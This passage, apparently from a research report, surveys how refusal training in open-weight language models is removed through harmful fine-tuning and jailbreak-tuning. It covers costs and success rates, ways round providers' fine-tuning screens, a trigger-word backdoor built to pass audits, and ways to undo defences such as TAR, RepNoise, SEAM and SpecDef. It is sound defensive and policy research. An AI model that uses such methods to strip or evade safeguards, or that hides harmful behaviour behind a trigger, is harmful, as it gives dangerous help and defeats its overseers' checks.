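The ratio is rough. The 200 dollars was an upper limit, and for the 70-billion-weight model it covered generating the training examples as well as renting the GPU. It didn't include the researchers' time, which probably cost far more than the GPU rental. That cost matters for the first team to attempt a removal, but much less once the method is routine. The pretraining figure leaves out data, failed experiments and the salaries of a large staff.

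The gap between the cost of removing refusals and the cost of pretraining has since widened. In 2024 Volkov removed the refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. That is about a millionth of the pretraining cost of the older Llama 2 model. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta reported using 5.0 million GPU-hours to pretrain Llama 4 Scout, nearly three times the figure for the largest Llama 2 model, and on a newer type of chip.

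The ratio measures how much an attacker gets for free. Few criminal groups could pretrain a leading model, but many people can find 200 dollars. The absolute cost matters more for judging the safeguard itself. It would be hard to justify assuming that attackers couldn't afford these experiments, although removal costs more for the very largest models because of the hardware they need.

### Why so little training is enough

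The fine-tuning is cheap because refusal training hides knowledge without removing it from the weights. Lermen and colleagues saw some evidence of this when a simple change to the prompt cut the refusals of the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models from nearly all requests to between 35 and 55 per cent. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes tests on Llama 3 models in which dangerous abilities grew with model size once the testers had removed the safeguards.

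*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers a more precise explanation. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it chooses each token based on the request and everything it has written so far. The opening of a reply therefore strongly influences the rest. In the paper's test, the smallest Llama 2-Chat model began 96 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

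They then tested the base model, which had no refusal training. It gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the requests. When they forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned in pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

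To find out whether real refusal training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model with its base model at each position in a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₜ = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v at position t, and q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token. Both depend on the request and the part of the harmful answer before position t. The sum runs over all possible tokens. Dₜ is zero where the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

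The chat model's divergence from the base model was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. The rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent as the researchers supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer.

Harmful fine-tuning also changed the start of the reply most. With 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates to the weights, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. If an attacker can change how replies begin, most of the rest of the harmful reply follows without further effort.

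Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to ordinary training methods. People who write example refusals start with the refusal, and they don't naturally write examples that stop halfway through bomb instructions and refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies. A model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so the training almost never penalises that part.

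This account fits the evidence well, although it may be incomplete, and it suggests that developers could respond by training models to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a way of ordering training examples that made suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strong, on average across three models. The models trained this way also held up better when testers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, but the testers did not change the weights. A person who has the weights can train against the later tokens too, so deeper refusals may make removal harder without preventing it. Volkov also notes that some methods of removing refusals need no training.

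### Jailbreak-tuning

Jailbreak-tuning is a later variant of the plain harmful fine-tuning in the table. The attacker adds a jailbreak, a prompt pattern used to get past refusals, to the requests in the training data, then uses the same pattern when prompting the finished model. The training in effect makes the model especially vulnerable to that jailbreak.

Bowen and colleagues described the method in 2024, and Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a larger scale in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They used StrongREJECT, a test of 60 forbidden requests that scores answers from 0 for useless to 1 for fully compliant, specific and convincing. Fine-tuning on harmful examples alone brought OpenAI's GPT-4o to about 0.35. Adding an innocent-looking instruction about style to the same examples raised the score to 0.7 or more, and the most effective jailbreaks reached at least 0.8 on nearly every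 model. Three of the four OpenAI models they checked for general ability kept it.

Altering a closed model cost about 50 dollars on average and took one and a half to four hours. The open-weight models took about 15 minutes each. Altering GPT-4.1, then the newest OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, took less than an hour, including ten minutes of the researchers' own time.

Murphy and colleagues can't fully explain why adding a jailbreak makes such a difference. They found that jailbreaks that work better as ordinary prompts also tend to work better in fine-tuning, though they had few data points. If the link holds, a developer could look for its model's worst fine-tuning weaknesses by testing prompts, which is much cheaper than fine-tuning.

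Jailbreak-tuning has less of an advantage over plain harmful fine-tuning when the model is open-weight. In the TamperBench tests, Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning reached an average StrongREJECT score of 0.84, against 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for the LoRA version. This is probably because jailbreak-tuning is more effective with a small amount of harmful data. A customer of a hosted service has to use little harmful data to avoid notice, but somebody with the weights can use as much as they like. Developers of open-weight models would therefore gain little from a defence that stopped only jailbreak-tuning.

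### Ordinary models in 2026

TamperBench (Hossain et al., 2026) tested 21 models, five of which had extra defences against tampering. For each model, it searched for the most harmful altered version that kept at least nine-tenths of the original's score on a demanding general exam. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

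Size did not protect the larger models tested. In a smaller set of tests, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion reached 0.93. Both are still far smaller than the leading open-weight models, so TamperBench does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 would be as vulnerable. But the results so far do not suggest that ordinary refusals become harder to remove as models grow, except that larger models need more expensive hardware.

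StrongREJECT gives high scores to answers that are specific and convincing, but Murphy and colleagues point out that it doesn't check whether they are correct. A small model can score well with confident instructions that would never work. The removal experiments therefore establish that refusal training can be removed cheaply and that models keep most of their general ability, but not that any particular altered model is dangerous, which is what matters if the pledge is read as being about risk.

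### The comparison with closed models

Developers of open-weight models can fairly reply that people also jailbreak and fine-tune closed models. If OpenAI can keep a pledge despite this, it may seem unfair to say that a company like Meta cannot.

The evidence supports a good part of this objection. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents, and OpenAI's checks on the training data flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. Two years later, Murphy and colleagues removed refusals from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They got past the training-data screens run by OpenAI and by Amazon, which hosted the Anthropic model, while Google's service had no screen. The providers have since replaced these models and may have improved their checks.

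Better screening catches some harmful training examples but not all. GPT-4, used as a judge, recognised all 100 of the harmful examples that OpenAI's own checks had missed. But none of the screening tools, including GPT-4, caught ten examples that Qi and colleagues wrote with no openly harmful content. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on these ten raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 87 per cent. Testing the model after fine-tuning can also miss the problem. Qi and colleagues trained one version to misbehave only when a request contained certain trigger words. It gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of test requests without the trigger, so it would probably pass an audit, but to 63 per cent of requests with the trigger.

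The parallel is weaker for closed models that customers can't fine-tune. Jailbreak prompts often make a model more compliant but also make its answers worse. When Murphy and colleagues tried several strong ones on unaltered models, all scored below 0.6, well below the best results from jailbreak-tuning.

The larger difference is that a host keeps control of the model. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo stays on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can apply filters and ban users, and the customer can't copy it. OpenAI can also add its own refusal examples to the data a customer submits. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, mixing 100 such examples with 100 harmful ones cut the rate of harmful answers from 92 to 23 per cent. They reported their findings to OpenAI before publication so that it could improve its defences.

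Meta could not do the same for downloaded copies of Llama 2. Lermen and colleagues kept their altered model and training data private, which was about all anyone could do to limit the damage, but this did not stop others from doing the same work. Volkov notes that a good refusal-free version of Llama 3 70B was public within 20 days. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe a general asymmetry in which the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls every later update to the weights.

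A provider's powers help only if it notices the abuse and acts on it, and even then it can't take back an answer it has already given. Closed models are also somewhat more capable, so a successful attack on one may yield more dangerous help. Murphy and colleagues therefore advise companies and policymakers to treat the release of any model that users can fine-tune, open or closed, as the release of its "evil twin" as well. A company that sells fine-tuning with weak checks may be breaking its own pledge, and it has less excuse than an open releaser because it could tighten the checks at any time. Such a breach would be a reason to hold closed developers to their promises, but it wouldn't justify open releasers in counting removable refusals as a lasting safeguard.

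## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models can't control what people do with downloaded weights, but they can choose which weights to publish. That choice matters because two models that behave the same at release may respond very differently to harmful fine-tuning. Since 2023, researchers have looked for ways to train a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails. If a method worked, a developer could promise a safeguard that lasts up to a stated attack budget.

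Fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the answers in a set of examples. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far.

A successful attack produces a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them by which of these two properties each one aims to prevent. Twelve use *anchoring*, which aims to stop harmful fine-tuning from teaching the model to comply. The other three use *self-destruction*, which lets the model learn to comply but aims to make that training ruin its general ability.

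### Four templates

All fifteen defences fit one or more of four templates, which are losses that the developer minimises before release. In the table, θ stands for the model's weights. The harmful loss H(θ) is the model's average error in predicting compliant answers to harmful requests, so an attacker wants it low. The capability loss C(θ) is its average error on ordinary tasks, and the safety loss S(θ) is its error in predicting refusals of harmful requests. Every template includes the alignment loss, A(θ) = S(θ) + C(θ), because the developer wants a safe and useful model.

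| Template | Loss the developer minimises | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max A(θ + δ) + λC(θ), over all δ in Δ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | A(θ) − βH(θ) + αP(θ) | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | A(θ) + λR(θ′) | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | A(θ) + K(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

The Greek letters α, β and λ are numbers that set how much each term counts.

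In the robust-basin template, δ is a change to the weights or activations, and Δ is the set of changes the developer prepares for. The maximum is reached at the change in Δ that damages alignment most. Training minimises this maximum to produce a model that stays safe and useful anywhere in a small region around the released weights. Vaccine, for example, trains a model to refuse while disturbing its activations.

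Information removal raises the harmful loss directly, through the term −βH(θ). It also adds a purge term, P(θ), which is large when the model's activations on harmful text still carry usable information.

In a look-ahead defence, the developer simulates an attack during training and uses a term R to penalise any property that the attacked weights θ′ should not have. If R penalises compliance, the defence is an anchor. CTRAP uses the same template to make an attacked model self-destruct. It simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token.

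A coupling trap adds a term, K(θ), so that fine-tuning the model to do better on harmful data also makes it worse on ordinary data. It does this without simulating an attack. SDD creates the same link through its choice of training examples, which teach the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to stop answering this way should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

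Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness. Each prepares the model for an attacker who makes a bounded change or trains for a short time, and nothing maintains the protection after release. Enough training therefore moves the weights out of the region where the defence works. The argument is sound, but it leaves open how much training is enough. A defence that took a million dollars to wear down would still be worth having, so measurements of how much training a defence withstands matter more than the form of its loss.

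### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is a look-ahead defence that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its main version should keep people from restoring a model's expert knowledge of biological, chemical or computer attacks. The team took the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model and first gave it an ordinary, removable safeguard, by pushing its activations on hazardous text towards fixed random patterns. They then repeated the following cycle 750 times:

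1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. At several points during this simulated attack, measure the copy's tamper-resistance loss, T, and average the gradients to get g₁.
3. Measure the original model's retain loss, Q, on ordinary text, and compute its gradient, g₂.
4. Discard the copy and update the original weights: θ ← θ − η(λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂).

Here η is the learning rate, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. For biology, the team weighted resistance four times as heavily as ordinary ability.

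An exact g₁ would account for how a change to the original weights alters every step of the simulated attack, but calculating this takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead measures the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights as if the two were the same. It also saves computation by treating the intermediate stages of one simulated attack as several shorter attacks.

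Much depends on the choice of T. MLAC, an earlier look-ahead defence, simply maximises the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker only had to carry on. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions:

E = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is again the probability that a model gives to token v. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. T is the negative of the entropy on hazardous text, so minimising T pushes the attacked model towards random guessing. With this choice of T, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

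The retain loss protects ordinary ability:

Q(θ) = M(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

M(θ) is the model's usual error in predicting ordinary text, and h(θ) stands for its activations on that text. θ₀ is the set of weights at the start of the 750 cycles. The squared distance penalizes any drift in the model's internal representation of ordinary text.

### How well TAR resists

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is close to dangerous. Guessing gets 25 per cent right. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, most of them 500 steps long, and repeated each attack three times. They measured general ability with MMLU, leaving out the subjects closest to the hazardous one. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

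| Subject | WMDP, unprotected | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | WMDP, best alternative after attack (average) | MMLU, unprotected | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On average TAR did far better than the alternatives, which were mostly unlearning methods not designed to withstand fine-tuning. But an average over attacks overstates the protection, because an attacker can try several and keep the best result. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model's score at 30 per cent or below. Six brought it above 50 per cent, and the most successful brought it to 68, almost the score of the unprotected model. No attack brought the chemistry version above 38 per cent or the cybersecurity version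 above 36.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varies against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that need relatively little compute. This gap matters because the family includes LoRA, which is widely used. They also found that they could close particular gaps. After they added one troublesome kind of attack to those simulated during training, attacks of that kind restored the model's biology score to only 29.7 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent before the change. The improvement is encouraging, but it also suggests that the developer must anticipate an attack to be well protected against it.

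Protection also lowered the model's general ability by 10.6 percentage points on average. A developer whose models compete on such scores would be reluctant to accept that drop, particularly if its rivals did not.

Legitimate users can still fine-tune a TAR model. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent and its hazardous-biology score by only two points. However, when TAR successfully resists an attack, the model's general ability also collapses. A user whose data happened to include hazardous material could therefore end up with a bad model without knowing why.

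All these results concern knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version of TAR to protect refusals, and it worked much less well. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9 per cent of the time, against 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama model. This version of TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. A developer could not fairly cite the biology figures as evidence that its model's refusals will last.

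### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In an earlier version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They ran 28 attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. In the 2025 conference version, they claim resistance to only hundreds of steps.

The change came after Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) independently re-tested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that its resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a bug in a widely used software library, which had overridden their random seeds, the numbers that determine how a program shuffles its data. As a result, their test attacks had presented examples only in orders already used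 in TAR's training. With the bug fixed, the protection held consistently for 500 steps and varied from run to run after that.

They also found that their supposedly ordinary training data contained a lot of hazardous material, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

The lower figure, 500 steps, is the one to use. It is still respectable, given that the simulated attacks in training lasted only 64 steps and longer simulations gave longer protection. But 500 steps is a low barrier. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier security research that few realistic attackers have the resources for 100 steps but not 1,000.

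### Turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Noising*, is the clearest example of information removal. It targets the internal representations of harmful material that refusal training leaves in place. The developer minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = stability + α × noise − β × ascent

The stability term is the model's error on harmless text, which training lowers to keep the model useful. The ascent term is its error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training raises this error. The noise term measures how much the model's activations on harmful text differ from random noise. Without this term, a model can become bad at producing harmful text while its inner layers still hold most of what it would need to regain that ability.

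Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. Before the attacks, the models with and without RepNoise both scored 0.05. Afterwards, the model without RepNoise scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the model with it scored between 0.08 and 0.13. They also tried more refusal training, on 10,000 further examples, but it gave no protection. The model with this extra training scored about 0.75 after every attack, even the weakest, which had raised the unprotected model's score only to 0.47.

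The attack examples in this experiment were new to the model but came from the same collection as those used for the defence. Rosati and colleagues claim protection only under that condition, although a real attacker can use any data. In a comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues, harmful requests to a model defended with RepNoise succeeded 74.5 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, slightly more often than with ordinary refusal training.

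Rosati and colleagues also list four conditions that any such defence should meet, which are useful for assessing a developer's claims. Harmful fine-tuning should take more training steps than the attacker can run (resistance). The model should keep its ordinary abilities (stability). The protection should extend to harmful examples that the developer did not use (generalisation), and the model should still be fine-tunable for harmless purposes (trainability).

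### Making harmful training ruin the model

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue that most defences only make an attacker work longer, because following the gradient of the harmful loss still produces a harmful model. Their defence, SEAM, leaves that gradient usable but makes following it degrade the model's general capabilities.

Let gₕ be the gradient on harmful examples and gₒ the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM's central term is the cosine of the angle between them:

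K(θ) = gₕ · gₒ / (‖gₕ‖ ‖gₒ‖)

K is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The developer trains the model to make K as low as possible. An attacker who takes a small step of size η against gₕ changes the ordinary loss by approximately −η gₕ · gₒ, which equals −η‖gₕ‖‖gₒ‖K. If K is −1, the ordinary loss rises by about η‖gₕ‖‖gₒ‖, so each step that makes the model more compliant with harmful requests also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

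A short attack might do too little damage to matter, so SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, which forces the attacker to take more of these damaging steps. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Computing exactly how K changes with the weights would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang, Zhu and Wang estimate it from small differences between gradients.

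The researchers tested SEAM mainly on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and on four newer Llama and Qwen models of similar or smaller size. They report that the protected model stays largely harmless under weak attacks and becomes useless under strong ones, which they call a no-win situation for the attacker.

That conclusion assumes the attacker accepts the damage. The two gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but nothing keeps them opposed as the weights change. An attacker who notices the model getting worse can change the training to try to repair it. Self-destruction could also affect users who are adapting the model in good faith, because a few harmful examples in a large dataset could degrade it.

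### Slowing an attacker down

Many anchoring defences amount to making harmful fine-tuning slow. A model with a single weight shows how far this can work. Suppose that the weight is θ and that the harmful loss is

H(θ) = ½aθ²

The loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the attacker wants to be, and a measures how sharply the curve bends. The gradient is aθ, so each training step gives

θ ← θ − ηaθ = (1 − ηa)θ

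With a = 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, every step multiplies θ by 0.9. Shrinking θ to a tenth of its starting value takes about 22 steps (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9).

Suppose the developer flattens the curve before release, so that a = 0.1. Each step now multiplies θ by 0.99, and the same reduction takes about 229 steps. In a test with a fixed learning rate, the defence would therefore appear to slow the attack about tenfold. But the attack's speed depends only on the product ηa, and the attacker chooses η after seeing a. If the attacker raises the learning rate to 1, each step multiplies θ by 0.9 again, and the attack takes 22 steps, as before.

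Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real models in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, arguing that flattening the loss is unlikely to work because it allows larger learning rates. They attacked a model protected by TAR, which was designed to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value. The protection lasted for all 510 steps at the lowest learning rate they tried, but for only about 66 at a higher one.

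A real model has billions of weights, and this gives the developer another option. Add a second weight, φ, to the example:

H(θ, φ) = ½θ² + ½ × 10,000φ²

The curve is now extremely steep in the direction of φ. If the learning rate exceeds 0.0002 (2/10,000), each step overshoots by more than the last and φ grows without limit. At a safe rate of 0.0001, φ settles at once, but each step shrinks θ by only 0.01%, so reducing θ to a tenth of its starting value now takes about 23,000 steps. The steepness in φ limits the learning rate, which slows the attacker's progress in every other direction.

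### Locks and their limits

In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025), Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed using this effect as a lock that makes any further training too slow and unstable to be useful. They compared it to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music. Many countries forbid people to break such locks, so a model lock that a skilled person could open might still have some legal force.

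Rosati, Zeng and colleagues developed the idea into a method called SpecDef. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a huge number, then inserts layers that shrink the result by the same factor. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss becomes extremely steep in some directions. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than one percentage point. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model took less than 15 seconds.

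With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to restore hazardous biology knowledge to a protected Llama model failed at every learning rate tested. So did harmful fine-tuning of the 20-billion-weight model with LoRA. Optimisers that adapt to the curvature of the loss did not bypass the defence once the multiplier was high enough.

SpecDef has two serious defects as a safeguard for open-weight models. It blocks harmless as well as harmful fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition. Someone who knows it has been applied can also undo it, which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove for a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. An attacker can replace one layer with k layers, spreading the steepness so that each carries only the kth root of the original multiplier. For example, a multiplier of a million spread over three layers becomes 100 in each.

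Undoing the lock makes the model larger, but only in proportion to the number of added layers. In a test on a small, 360-million-weight model, undoing the strongest lock increased memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and made each training step take nearly three times as long. The same proportional increase would be a real obstacle for a model with a trillion weights, although anyone able to fine-tune such a model already has a lot of hardware.

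Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and security, where somebody is. Slowing training can help with safety, for example by preventing users from removing refusals by accident, but it can't guarantee security against a capable attacker. A pledge about weapons concerns security, so under the durability reading, slowing training would not be enough to keep it.

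The proof does not rule out defences that work in other ways. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, researchers at Apple restructure a model so that training it takes disproportionately more memory and computation than running it. They report that the defence withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked and that the model kept its original abilities.

### Longer rehearsals

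The best evidence of progress on protecting refusals comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), a paper mainly by researchers at Tsinghua University. It presents PATCHER, a look-ahead defence that addresses TAR's main practical problem. TAR needs a new simulated attack for every update to the model, so long simulations quickly require too much compute. PATCHER runs a long attack once and uses the result many times.

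Each cycle begins with about 300 steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning. The difference between the attacked weights and the original ones is the attack vector, δ. The developer then updates the original model 1,000 times, minimising

αS(θ + δ) + (1 − α)S(θ)

S is again the error in predicting refusals. The first term trains the model to refuse after someone adds the attack vector to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse in its released form. The researchers set α to 0.5 and ran 15 cycles. With α at 1, training could become unstable and leave the model giving incoherent answers.

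They also derive a bound on how misleading a shortened rehearsal can be. If the real attack lasts N steps and the simulated one lasts n, with n no larger than N, the relative error in the gradient used for the defence is at most about

η[M₁N + M₂G(N − n)]

M₁ and M₂ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses can bend, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the rehearsal shrinks the second term, which supports the basic idea of PATCHER. However, the first term grows with N whatever the developer does, and the attacker chooses N. The guarantee therefore weakens as the real attack gets longer, even if the rehearsal matches it perfectly.

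In the main tests, the team fine-tuned a protected Qwen model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and ordinary mathematics problems. The model then complied with 18, 18 and 27 per cent of the requests in three sets of harmful requests, against 56, 39 and 59 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The protected model learned the mathematics about as well as the unprotected one. In the same tests, models protected by TAR complied more often than those with no special protection. PATCHER also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts, although its developers had not trained the model for that.

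The extra training time is manageable. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, or 1.55 times when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate chips. TAR took 2.5 times as long.

These are large improvements over earlier attempts to make refusals last, but they depend on how well the developer anticipates the attack. The figures above come from attacks using data similar to that in PATCHER's simulated attacks. With one unfamiliar dataset, compliance on the first set of requests rose to 71 per cent, against 76 per cent for the ordinary model. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and simulations longer than about 300 steps brought little further benefit. The main model had only 1.5 billion weights, and the largest had 8 billion. PATCHER would probably stop some careless or poorly equipped attackers. But Zloczower and colleagues found that continued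 training increased harmfulness in all 72 of their attacks on six other defences. A developer would need to test PATCHER against similarly long attacks before promising that its refusals will last.

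## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals gives a person access only to what the model has learned. If a model never learned how to handle a dangerous virus, it may still give instructions, but they will probably be wrong. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering dangerous material from the data before pretraining, or try to remove it afterward through unlearning. Unlearning is much cheaper because developers can apply it to an existing model, but filtering has so far proved harder to undo.

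### Unlearning after training

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the unlearning method that other researchers most often use for comparison in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The same paper introduced the WMDP questions on which Tamirisa and colleagues later tested TAR. The method, representation misdirection for unlearning or RMU, works on the model's activations. The developer picks a random direction, u, and trains a few of the model's layers to minimise

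‖h(d) − cu‖² + α‖h(o) − h₀(o)‖²

Here h(d) is the model's activations on dangerous text, h(o) is its activations on ordinary text, and h₀(o) is the original model's activations on that same ordinary text. The constant c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary ability. The first term pushes the activations on all dangerous text towards one random pattern, which leaves little useful information for the later layers to process. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. RMU disturbs only a narrow window of layers, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), and this kind of method takes little compute.

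Unlearning succeeds on WMDP if the model's score falls towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing while its MMLU score stays up. However, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder set of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately so it can't compare the options.

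### Whether the knowledge is gone

A low score after unlearning can mean that the facts are gone from the weights, or only that the model can no longer retrieve them. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) fine-tuned a model on 80 per cent of the facts it had been made to unlearn, then tested it on the other 20 per cent. The facts were chosen to give little help in guessing one another, so fine-tuning on some could not teach the model the rest. The model recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the test, so most of the "forgotten" facts must still have been in the weights.

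Newer methods vary widely on the same test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that a refined version of RMU lowered an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 28.0 per cent, but fine-tuning on the other facts then raised it to 50.5 per cent. With a combination of methods that included the paper's own, the biology score rose only from 22.8 to 26.4 per cent.

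Some attacks restore knowledge unrelated to the attacker's data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a few related samples fully restored what models had unlearned, and that attacks aimed at biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so the models must have kept that knowledge despite the unlearning.

Recovery can also be very fast. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the knowledge eventually returned under every method, and the methods differed only in how quickly this happened.

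A higher score after fine-tuning does not always mean that hidden facts have returned. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model that unlearning had left with a general accuracy of only 26 per cent. Fine-tuning raised its score on the unlearned subject by 17 percentage points, but it also partly repaired the damaged model, raising general accuracy to 55 per cent. Most of the 16 clear recoveries in the study, though, came from models that had not collapsed.

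Better unlearning methods may not solve the problem. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested an idealised version by training a pretrained model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of fine-tuning reversed the unlearning. The model had learned to answer as if it lacked the information, but its weights still held the information from pretraining.

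### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model that never learned dangerous facts would be harder to tamper with. They pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for some models and removed text related to biological threats for the others.

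Their filter had to check hundreds of millions of documents with little computation. The team used a language model to compile a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 91 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then scored the rest, and the filter removed those that scored as too close to the dangerous subject. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation used to train the model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

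The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder biology questions, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On multiple-choice questions, a post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, lowered the score slightly further. But circuit breaking soon failed when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless general text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, so a hospital or legal publisher that fine-tuned one for its own use would be unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

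The filtered models also withstood deliberate attack by fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences in the comparison withstood.

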